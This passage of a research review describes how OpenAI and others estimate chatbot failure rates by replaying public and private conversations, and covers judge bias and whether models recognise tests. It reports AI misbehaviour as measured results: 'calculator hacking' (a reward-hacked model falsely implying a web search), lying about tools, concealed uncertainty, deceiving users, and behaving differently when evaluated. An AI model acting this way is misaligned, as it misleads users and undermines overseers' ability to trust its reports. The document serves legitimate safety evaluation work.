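| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, violent wrongdoing | 24.9 to 15.9 | 26.2 to 15.9 | 2.1% to 2.9% |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, sexual content | 53.0 to 88.7 | 56.2 to 37.8 | 6.6% to 3.9% |

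Half of these misses are ties. No model failed on any of the selected extremism prompts, so that part of the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. The ties can fairly be counted against the selected prompts, since a test that every model passes can't forecast changes, but this is a different problem from predicting the wrong direction. Without extremism, the random sample scores 9 of 10 and the selected prompts score 7 of 10, and the two methods disagree only on violent wrongdoing.

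The random sample also did better only on the larger changes. In the other 14 cases, where the real rate moved by less than a factor of 1.5, the random sample was right 8 times and the selected prompts 9 times. Both results are close to guessing, which isn't surprising with so little change to predict. Overall, the random sample was right in 20 of 27 cases and the selected prompts in 16. This is decent evidence that random samples are better at predicting large changes, but it comes from one company and a handful of related models.

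Predicting the actual failure rate is harder, because models fail far more often on selected prompts than in real use, and the ratio between the two rates varies. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content on 16.9% of the prompts selected for that category and in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies in real use, a ratio of about 1,200 to 1. For sexual content, the ratio was about 60 to 1.

Williams and colleagues therefore converted the selected-prompt results into estimates of real rates. For each category, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. With only three points, one unusual result can greatly change the line's slope. For example, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the selected prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The real figure was 11.4, and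 the random sample gave an estimate of 12.0.

The random sample was more accurate for six of the nine categories, while the selected prompts did better on harassment, self-harm and violence. The study's planned statistical test gives *p* = 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. However, the researchers found and corrected an error in the selected-prompt estimates after they had seen the real rates. The correction helped the selected prompts, raising *p* from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers say the corrected result "should not be described as confirmatory", so it is best read as a hint that random samples also estimate rates better.

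### Why a new model can look safer than it is

A test made from one model's failures is biased against that model. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 100 out of 100,000 prompts, and 40 of the prompts they fail on are the same. If a tester builds a benchmark from the old model's 100 failures, the old model will fail on all of them and the new one on only 40%. The new model will look much safer, but users would run into just as many failures as before, because the benchmark leaves out the other 60 prompts that the new model fails on.

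OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card reports results on prompts from people trying to break o3-mini, rather than on prompts from ordinary conversations. On this set, o3-mini gave acceptable replies 26% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 63% for o1. OpenAI said it expected o3-mini to score low because the set was created against that model.

Testers can reduce this bias by collecting failures from several models, as Zheng and colleagues did, or by choosing prompts without looking at any model's reply. OpenAI's WildChat test used the second method, ranking conversations by the user's last message. Neither method helps with failures that only a new model has.

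### What selected prompts are good for

Testers need far fewer replies to compare models when they use selected prompts. Suppose one model fails in 20 of every 100,000 ordinary replies and another in 40. A tester would need roughly 118,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the same two models failed on 20% and 40% of a selected set, about 80 replies from each would be enough. The smaller test shows which model handles difficult requests better, which may be exactly what a developer wants to know after training a model to resist them.

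Tests built from selected prompts are also more likely to reveal rare and severe failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. A tester who starts with the most dangerous requests might find it in an afternoon. A single reply with working instructions for a weapon is enough to show that the model can produce them. For this reason, Williams and colleagues want companies to keep using stress tests alongside replay.

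Passing a test built from selected prompts is limited evidence that a model will behave safely in real use. All four GPT-5 models passed every selected extremism prompt, yet each produced some extremist content in real use.

Testers can combine the two approaches if they record how they chose the prompts. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for it. Suppose a content filter gives a high score to 1,000 of 100,000 conversations. The tester replays all 1,000, plus a random 1,000 of the other 99,000, and finds 50 failures in the first group and one in the second. Each conversation in the second group stands for 99, so the estimate for the whole collection is 50 + 99 = 149 failures, or about 0.15%. A benchmark that keeps only the highest-scoring conversations can't produce this estimate, because it leaves out the rest.

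This method takes 2,000 replies instead of 100,000, and the tester still sees every high-scoring case. But two-thirds of the estimate comes from one reply. Because of sampling error, the true total could be from about 50 to 600, so the method works well only when the filter puts most of the failures in the high-scoring group.

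## Replaying a random sample on new models and checking it against real traffic

A tester who replays a plain random sample doesn't have to correct for how anyone selected the prompts. But requests to a free chatbot in 2023 may not cause the same failures, at about the same rate, as requests to a current product. Only a company with production traffic can check this directly, and OpenAI did so in 2026 for several of its models. Sheahan and Carroll describe the results in a blog post, and Williams and colleagues report a slightly different set of results in their paper on deployment simulation.

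### How OpenAI made the comparison

Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations at random from WildChat and removed the last reply from each. Five OpenAI models that reason at length before answering then wrote new replies: o3 and the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The paper covers only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The replays used the same safety systems as the live product, so the results describe ChatGPT as people use it, not the model alone.

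A model judge, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each new reply for 19 undesired behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, help with violent crime or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot emotionally. OpenAI calls the other eight misalignment, and most of them involve dishonesty. For example, a model might say it has finished a task when it hasn't, promise to keep working in the background, or claim to have taken a holiday. In the invented example, the chatbot's false claim to the tenant that it had just looked up the law would probably count as "lying about tools".

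The paper tracks 20 behaviours. It adds sexual content involving minors and spoken evaluation awareness (where a model's reasoning mentions that it is in a test) to the blog post's categories, but leaves out biological risks.

To find the real rates, OpenAI ran the same judge on ChatGPT conversations from after each model's release. It used about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 for each of the earlier GPT-5 models. It left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer interface, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The remaining conversations are mostly ordinary chat, the part of OpenAI's traffic that WildChat resembles most, so the errors would probably be larger for the company's traffic as a whole.

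### Scoring an estimate

The multiplicative error is the larger rate divided by the smaller, so an estimate three times too high scores the same as one three times too low. A ratio suits rare failures better than a difference because an error of 10 in 100,000 is small for a failure that occurs 300 times in 100,000 replies but large for one that occurs twice.

Ratios break down when one of the counts is zero, so Williams and colleagues first smooth every rate. If the judge marks *K* of *N* replies as failures, they use

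(*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1)

instead of *K*/*N*. Suppose the judge finds 12 failures in 100,000 WildChat replays and 75 in 200,000 real replies. The smoothed rates are

12.5/100,001 = 12.5 in 100,000

75.5/200,001 = 37.7 in 100,000

and the error is 37.7/12.5, or about 3×. Smoothing barely changes this example, since the raw counts give 3.1×. If the replays had contained no failures at all, the raw ratio would be infinite, while the smoothed one is about 75×.

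When neither sample contains any failures, smoothing gives the replays a rate of 0.5 per 100,000 and the larger real sample a rate of 0.25 per 100,000, so the score shows a 2× error even though the observed rates match. For very rare failures, the score therefore partly reflects the sizes of the samples.

Chance also accounts for some of the error. Twelve failures in 100,000 replies are compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 21 in 100,000. The real rate in the example is 37.5 in 100,000, so the underlying error could be between 1.8× and 6×.

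### How rare a failure can be before the sample misses it

A failure with a true rate of 0.003% has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replays. The chance of missing it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *p* is the failure rate and *N* is the number of replays. When *p* is small, this is very close to e<sup>−*Np*</sup>, and here *Np* is 3, which gives about 5%.

Seeing a failure once isn't enough to estimate how common it is. At this rate, one sample might contain one case and another five, with no change in the model. OpenAI warns in its announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

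Finding a type of failure that nobody has listed takes more data. Williams and colleagues had a model search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and assumed it would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing one. With about 700,000 conversations, the search should find any kind that occurs in more than 0.00286% of them.

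That figure is based on a much stricter standard than the similar 0.003% for WildChat, since a failure at that rate would appear 20 times on average in the 700,000 conversations. By the same standard, 100,000 WildChat replays would reliably reveal only new failures that occur in at least 0.02% of replies, or one in 5,000.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the Good–Turing estimator to calculate the chance that the next conversation contains a type of failure not yet seen in the sample. This chance is roughly the number of types that have appeared exactly once, divided by the sample size. If 30 types each appeared once in 100,000 replies, the chance would be about 0.03%.

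The researchers tried this on 5,851 coding-agent sessions from SWE-Chat. The estimate depends heavily on the labels, because a judge that splits failures into finer types will produce more types with a single case. The labels also differed on whether a session had failed at all. The researchers' judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, found no failure in 255 of the 993 sessions that SWE-Chat's own judge had marked as failures.

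### How close the WildChat estimates came

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44× with WildChat prefixes and 1.75× with recent private ones. If a failure really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical estimate would be too high at about 24 or too low at about 4 with WildChat, and about 17 or 6 with private data. Private data is clearly better (*p* = 0.00014), which is expected if the estimate depends on how closely the prefixes resemble current use. But the WildChat conversations are two to three years old and come from different people, and the error with them is 40% larger, a smaller gap than the differences between WildChat and its successors might suggest.

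WildChat was much less useful for comparing two models. Replaying its conversations correctly predicted which model would do better 63.9% of the time, significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing (*p* = 0.0025). The task is hard because the models' rates were often close. Even private replay did little better than guessing when the change in disallowed content was small.

Some predictions also miss by much more than the average. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11. If a tester finds a failure in 20 of 100,000 WildChat replays, an average-sized error would put the real rate at about 8 or 49 per 100,000, but to be 95% sure the tester would have to allow for anything from about 2 to 220. That range is narrow enough to tell a failure that happens once in a thousand replies from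 one that happens once in a million, but too wide to show whether an update had cut the rate by a third.

The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a line. The paper reports a correlation of 0.91 for private replay, although for a somewhat different set of models.

A correlation of this kind can make a method look more accurate than it is, because some failures are common in every model and others are always rare. For example, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both concealed uncertainty in about 245 of every 100,000 real replies and gave unsafe help with self-harm in about 4 or 5. A method that captured only these lasting differences would produce a fairly high correlation without detecting anything specific to the new model.

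Sheahan and Carroll therefore also ranked the models on each behaviour, once by their WildChat rate and once by their real rate, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The average rank correlation over 18 behaviours was 0.57, and a test that shuffled the data gave *p* = 0.00002. With five models, swapping the first and third in an otherwise correct ranking gives a rank correlation of 0.6. The 0.57 is much better evidence than the 0.65 that WildChat picks up something about the individual model, and it fits with the modest success rate on pairs.

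### Judging without the model's reasoning

For the misalignment categories, OpenAI's judge had access to the model's reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its reply. Outside testers usually don't, because companies generally don't publish raw traces. Some of the categories almost require the trace. For example, OpenAI defines "fabricated facts" as presenting something as true after indicating in the reasoning that it isn't.

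Suppose a new model is given the tenant's conversation, and its reasoning includes doubt about the section number, but its reply states flatly that the citation is correct. A judge needs access to the reasoning to detect the concealed uncertainty, because the reply alone might reflect real confidence.

OpenAI repeated the WildChat test with the reasoning hidden from the judge. The judge still saw the final reply and any tool use, so it could often detect that a model hadn't run the search it claimed to have run.

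| Average error on misalignment categories | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Judge sees the reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Judge doesn't see the reasoning | 3.1× | 4.0× |

Sheahan and Carroll say in a footnote that their figures differ from the paper's because they included more models. They call the differences slight, but adding o3 and GPT-5 raised WildChat's average error from 2.5× to 3.6×, so it must have done much worse on those two. If nothing else differed, its average error for them would be 5× or 6×, though this is only a rough figure because the categories weren't quite the same. Still, it suggests that the average of 2.44× could have been noticeably higher with different models.

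Hiding the reasoning increased the error relatively little on average. In the paper's data, the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.115), though with so few categories the test could easily have missed a real increase. Sheahan and Carroll found that the increase varied by category and was largest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. An outside tester would be wise to leave that category out or report it separately.

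The insiders' advantage may shrink as models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, meaning how much a monitor can learn from its reasoning, had fallen compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak, one of the paper's main authors, told the news site Transformer that he was "deeply worried" by the trend. If a model's reasoning no longer reveals when it is bluffing, OpenAI's own count of such failures becomes less reliable, and so does any check of a WildChat estimate against that count.

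### Calculator hacking

One failure in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking is a good test of the method because no tester would have thought to look for it. At release, the model tended to do arithmetic with its web browser tool. Asked for 18% of 2,450, for example, it might enter the calculation into the tool and then act as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, where a model learns in training to earn a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. The answer may well be correct, but the user gets a false impression of where it came from.

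In GPT-5.1, this was the most common misaligned behaviour that OpenAI tracked in these models. It was also the only significant new kind of misalignment that the company knows of in ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on replayed private conversations and concluded that it would have exposed the behaviour before release. However, they already knew about the problem when they ran the search, and common failures are the easiest to find.

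Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 also showed the failure in the WildChat replays, at a rate similar to that in real use. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote most of the original replies, and it had no browser to misuse. The old conversations only had to contain ordinary questions involving numbers for GPT-5.1 to fail. This is the best evidence so far that replaying old conversations can reveal new problems, because the data contained no sign of this one.

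Private replay then failed badly on the same behaviour for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They had predicted a large improvement over GPT-5.2, which had a real rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled. They acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

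In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports seeing no calculator hacking in that model's replays. The company had improved its replay software by then, so this result is more reassuring than the GPT-5.4 forecast. But it comes from replays of private conversations, and the absence of this behaviour would be worth confirming in real traffic.

### Old conversations or an unfaithful replay?

Replay can go wrong because users now ask for different things, or because the model behaves differently in the replay than it does in the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these for GPT-5.4 by running it on two sets of private prefixes. One set came from conversations with GPT-5.2, as in a real forecast, and the other from conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. In their notation, where the arrow points from the new model to the source of the prefixes, the forecast divided by the real rate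 splits into two factors:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2)/*r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2)/*r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4)/*r*(5.4)].

The first factor on the right compares old prefixes with current ones, using the same model and replay software. The last factor compares a replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations with what GPT-5.4 did in the originals, so it would be 1, apart from chance, if the replay were perfectly faithful. The two factors can cancel out, making the forecast look perfect when it isn't, as would happen if old prefixes halved the rate and an unfaithful replay doubled it.

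The largest errors came mainly from the replay. If the replay had been perfectly faithful, the worst error would have been about 2.5×. Old prefixes can therefore account for a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21× error on calculator hacking, and the replay accounts for the other factor of at least 8.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their sampling system differed from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. The GPT-5.6 system card partly supports this. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error for disallowed content was 1.2×, and most of the errors were small enough to be due to chance. For misalignment, the median error was 1.5×, and several errors were too large to be due to chance.

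All of these measurements used private conversations, so they don't show how much each source of error contributes for WildChat. The GPT-5.2 prefixes were a few months old and came from the same product. WildChat's are years older and come from different users, so the conversations probably account for a larger share of its error.

An outside tester's replay would also be less faithful than OpenAI's. Sheahan and Carroll could run WildChat through ChatGPT's full safety systems, but outsiders normally reach a model through the developer interface, which doesn't add ChatGPT's hidden instructions, its search tool or some of its filters. A behaviour like calculator hacking can't occur if the tester hasn't connected a browser. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning to imitate an outsider's position but kept its other advantages, so the 2.44× figure is probably better than an outsider would achieve with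 the same conversations.

The real rates also change over time. For the typical behaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's instructions probably explain some of this. They measured GPT-5.4's real rates over two weeks in March 2026, and the errors might have been somewhat different in another fortnight. They now think that using only the most recent conversations would have worked better than drawing on several months, which suggests that a collection that ended in 2024 would be less suitable for predicting current rates.

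It's also unclear whether models recognise WildChat replays as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of replayed private conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real traffic. That comparison doesn't cover WildChat, whose replays present old GPT-3.5 replies as the model's own and sometimes contain masked names.

### Would assuming no change have been just as good?

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that replay would estimate them better than simply assuming that each failure would be as common as in the previous model. The prediction was wrong. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for nine of the 20 behaviours. The replays used private GPT-5.2 conversations.

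| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of replay | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× | 1.0× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
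| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |

Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, scarcely more than half. The registered test, though, didn't count wins or compare multiplicative errors. It used the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count is under the forecast. For a forecast *p* and *K* failures in *N* replies, this is

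−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*,

and lower is better. On average over the 20 behaviours, replay scored slightly worse than assuming no change (*p* = 0.66).

This score gives common failures far more weight than rare ones. The gap between the two methods on fabricated facts counts about 70 times as much as the gap on extremism. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted heavily against replay, while lying about tools counted heavily in its favour. The other 17 behaviours together mattered much less than any one of these three. The test is a sound way to compare forecasts, but it provides little information about rare, serious failures.

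Replay is about as accurate as assuming no change when errors are measured as multiples, which gives every behaviour equal weight. The geometric mean error, which averages 1× and 4× to 2×, is 1.75× for replay and 1.80× for assuming no change. With an ordinary average, replay does worse (2.6× against 2.0×) because of the single 21× miss.

The forecasts that Williams and colleagues first registered in March 2026 did slightly worse than the simple rule (*p* = 0.64). Their updated forecasts from April seemed to do somewhat better (*p* = 0.20), but they then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simple rule look worse than it was. They corrected the error and reported the result, which was unfavorable to their own method.

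Replay is most useful for failures whose rates change. It was closer than the simple rule for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Lying about tools more than tripled in GPT-5.4, and replay forecast the new rate almost exactly. A developer deciding whether to release a model cares most about such jumps, and the simple rule can never predict one. But nobody knows in advance which failures will change, so a developer can't use replay only for those.

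WildChat's average error of 2.44× is larger than the 1.80× error from assuming that rates don't change from the previous model, although the WildChat figure covers three models and the other covers only GPT-5.4. Someone who already knew the previous model's real rates would probably do better to reuse them than to rely on WildChat estimates. But outside testers usually don't know those rates, because none are published for most companies' models. In that case, a rough estimate from WildChat is better than none.

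Williams and colleagues think replay has a fairly constant bias, which would cancel out if a tester compared two replays. OpenAI does this in the GPT-5.6 system card, where it compares GPT-5.6 Sol's replays with GPT-5.5's and forecasts a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content. If the company has published the old model's real rate, a tester can also multiply that rate by the ratio of the new model's replay rate to the old model's. For hate, replaying GPT-5.2 gave 14.3 in 100,000 and replaying GPT-5.4 gave 25.1. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate of 17.8 by 25.1/14.3 gives 31, which is closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 39.0 than the replay forecast of 25.1.

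For the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures, this correction would have lowered the average error for GPT-5.4 from about 1.5× to 1.4×, a small gain on one model. Assuming no change would have given an average error of 1.6×. An outsider could try the same correction with WildChat, starting from the real GPT-5.4 rates in the paper, but would need a judge that applies OpenAI's categories the way OpenAI does.

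### How independent the evidence is

OpenAI tested its own models with its own judge, and it benefits if people accept the method. As a precaution, Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses publicly. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. None of the three registered hypotheses concerned WildChat, so the WildChat results don't have the same protection against choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

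A fair comparison requires using the same judge for the replays and the real conversations, but the error then measures agreement between two sets of that judge's labels. If the judge misses half of all failures in both sets, the estimate still looks perfect even though both measured rates are half the true rates.

False alarms can make an estimate look more accurate than it is. Suppose a failure occurs in 2 of 100,000 replays and 20 of 100,000 real replies, a tenfold difference. If the judge also wrongly flags 10 harmless replies in each group, the counts become 12 and 30, and the difference appears to be only 2.5×. Many of the rates in this study are low enough for that to matter. Williams and colleagues say OpenAI had validated its judges for earlier system cards, but OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that its judge for fabricated facts is less precise.

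In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI said that its software for removing personal details might make the judge flag fabricated facts where there were none, and that the effect might differ between models. WildChat also has masked names, so a tester who finds an unusual number of fabricated facts should read some of the flagged replies before reporting the rate.

WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues say it's unclear whether it predicts the behaviour of other companies' models equally well. A replayed model continues from earlier replies by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which may resemble a later OpenAI model's own writing more than Claude's or Gemini's. But about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, so many offer little or no earlier reply to continue from. Differences between users may matter more. ChatGPT's audience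 in 2026 could be closer to WildChat's than a coding-focused product's audience is, or further from it than Claude's is, and only the other companies have the data to find out.

OpenAI has continued to use replay, but on its own traffic, so these later uses don't test WildChat again. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a run on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for that model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods.

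The follow-up on private data is also incomplete. The last step of the published method is to check each forecast after release. OpenAI said it couldn't do this fairly for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its replay software too much in the meantime, and it promised to prioritize such checks in future system cards.

Williams and colleagues ask other AI companies to test public collections against their own traffic. This would be fairly simple for a company like Anthropic or Google. The company would replay the same WildChat sample on a model it has already released, run the same judge on the replays and on its real conversations, and publish the pairs of rates without releasing any private text. If the average error stayed near 2.4× for a company whose models had no part in WildChat, outsiders would have much better grounds for using WildChat to test any company's models.

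## Comparing developers' models on the same public conversations

AI companies can't share their users' private conversations, so it's hard for them to test a competitor's model on realistic data. Published failure rates are also hard to compare, because companies differ in their users, their definitions of failure and their judges. With a public collection, a tester can send the same prompts to every model and give all the replies to one judge, and anyone can repeat the test.

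### OpenAI's test of 15 models

Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI. They asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They didn't use OpenAI's own categories of failure here, because companies disagree about what a chatbot may say. For each reply, the judge answered yes or no, gave a short reason and described any problem. A model's score was the share of its replies in which the judge found a problem.

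This score gives an invented fact the same weight as instructions for a weapon. People in ordinary chats rarely ask for anything dangerous, so the score probably depends mostly on everyday faults. It also applies to the models as software developers access them, not to the companies' chat apps.

A sample of 10,000 replies per model is too small to detect small differences reliably. If the judge would flag 1% of a model's replies in the long run, one sample would usually contain between 80 and 120 flagged replies. A model with a 1.5% rate would almost certainly look worse, but a model with a 1.2% rate might not. Models next to each other in the ranking may therefore have the same long-run rate.

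### Nearly the same ranking as Petri

Sheahan and Carroll compared their ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for alignment audits. In a Petri audit, an auditor model reads a short instruction describing a scenario, then plays the user and makes up the setting and the results of any tools the tested model calls. Another model grades the finished conversation. The scenarios are meant to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving users, helping with crimes, undermining human oversight or resisting shutdown.

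Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings. If there were no ties, these two figures together mean that moving one model two places would make the rankings identical.

The Petri scores came from a chart in *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 blog post by Jan Leike of Anthropic. Some points had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred those models' names from their release dates. A wrong guess could have changed the correlation slightly.

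It's surprising that the rankings agree so well, because the conversations have so little in common. Most of the WildChat conversations were very short and had nothing to do with oversight or shutdown. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right:

- **A broad safety signal.** A model that is careful and honest in everyday chats may also tend to behave well when the stakes are high, so WildChat would partly measure both.
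- **Ordinary failures in Petri.** Petri's totals may mostly reflect common faults such as making things up, complying too readily or refusing the wrong requests. WildChat would then agree with Petri without revealing much about serious misbehaviour.

Release dates probably also contribute to the agreement. Newer models tended to score higher on both tests, which would make the rankings similar even if the tests had nothing else in common. The agreement would be more convincing among models released within a few months of one another.

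Petri's more detailed results give some reason to distrust a single total, because the models had different strengths. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios on every model, and three judges scored each model's 362 conversations on many separate dimensions. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic steps that nobody had requested, while xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often about actions it had taken without being asked. Anthropic also warns that the size of a score depends on how many scenarios could provoke the behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. For example, adding more scenarios about invented facts would make a total look more like a WildChat score.

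### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could start by regrading the Petri conversations, labelling ordinary faults and high-stakes misbehaviour separately, and then rank the models on high-stakes misbehaviour alone. If WildChat scores no longer predicted that ranking, the original agreement probably came from ordinary faults. If they did predict it, release dates could still explain the agreement, and 11 models are too few to rule that out. With so few models, even a rank correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

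A more convincing experiment would train a copy of an open-weight model to make more everyday mistakes, such as bluffing about facts and claiming to have finished work it hadn't done. The training would include nothing about oversight, shutdown or serious crime. Researchers would then test the original and the copy with WildChat and Petri.

The copy should do worse on WildChat under either explanation. If everyday and high-stakes behaviour share a cause, the copy should also undermine oversight more often in the Petri audits, although nobody trained it to. If ordinary faults drive Petri's totals, the copy's total should get worse while its high-stakes score stays about the same. The researchers could also train a copy to misbehave only in high-stakes scenarios and check whether its WildChat score changed.

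This would avoid the problem of release dates, because the original and the copy would differ only in the added training. The result might still not apply to the differences between companies' models, which come from much more varied training.

### Does the judge favour its own company?

GPT-5.4 Thinking graded both OpenAI's models and other developers' models. It wasn't told which model had written each reply, but Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it might still have been "marking its own homework". The judge follows policies similar to those of OpenAI's other models, so it could grade their habits as correct and a competitor's as faults.

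A small bias in the judge could change the ranking. Suppose an OpenAI model and a competitor's model each fail in 200 of 10,000 replies, but the judge misses a fifth of the OpenAI model's failures. The count would be 160 for the OpenAI model and 200 for the competitor's, so the OpenAI model would look safer.

Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. The two rankings of the 15 models had a correlation of 0.971, and only 5 of the 105 pairs changed order, so the ranking doesn't depend on the quirks of one judge. But the original judge was also an OpenAI model, so this check can't detect a bias that the company's models share.

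Judge models can favour their own answers or those of related models, though the bias varies a lot. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges' ratings of the same answers. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six judges favoured their own answers, while the sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, had almost no overall bias. In earlier work it cites, Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured its own programming answers but marked down its own medical ones. These studies mostly concern the quality of answers, so the size of the bias could differ when a judge looks for misalignment.

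It's also hard to tell whether a judge that prefers its own company's model is showing favouritism or is correct that the model is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that separated the two using tasks with checkable answers. Most WildChat requests have no such answer, but judges from several companies could grade the same replies. If OpenAI's judges ranked OpenAI's models higher than Anthropic's and Google's judges did, the quality of the replies couldn't explain the difference, because every judge would have read the same text. The test would require only grading, since the replies already exist.

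The agreement with Petri is some evidence that the judge did not strongly favour OpenAI's models. If it had, those models should have ranked higher than they did with Petri, which is Anthropic's tool, but the 11 shared models were in almost the same order. A bias could still have widened or narrowed the gaps between models without changing their order, and the comparison doesn't cover the four models that had no Petri scores.

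### Do models recognise public conversations as tests?

If some models recognise a WildChat prompt as a test and behave better because of it, they will look safer than models that don't recognise it. This matters more when comparing models from different companies than when comparing two similar models from one company, because those two are likely to recognise tests about equally often.

OpenAI's results for private conversations are encouraging. The detector flagged 5.38% of real conversations and nearly every conventional test. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs of suspicion.

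| Sign that the model suspects a test | Real ChatGPT conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons about how someone is overseeing or scoring it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that this is a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

When the detector wrongly labelled a real conversation as a test, the user was often testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. WildChat probably contains plenty of both, so the detector might flag more of its conversations.

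Research on public transcripts began with *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to tell tests from real use. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

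*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated this work with newer tests and more varied real conversations, including some from ShareChat. The 12 models tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

These scores measure how well a model ranks transcripts, but not how often it mistakes a real one for a test. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge real recorded sessions with coding agents, and about half of the models' answers labelled the session a test. That is roughly ten times the rate for ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's study, though both the sessions and the questions were different. A false-alarm rate measured with one detector on one kind of conversation doesn't apply to others.

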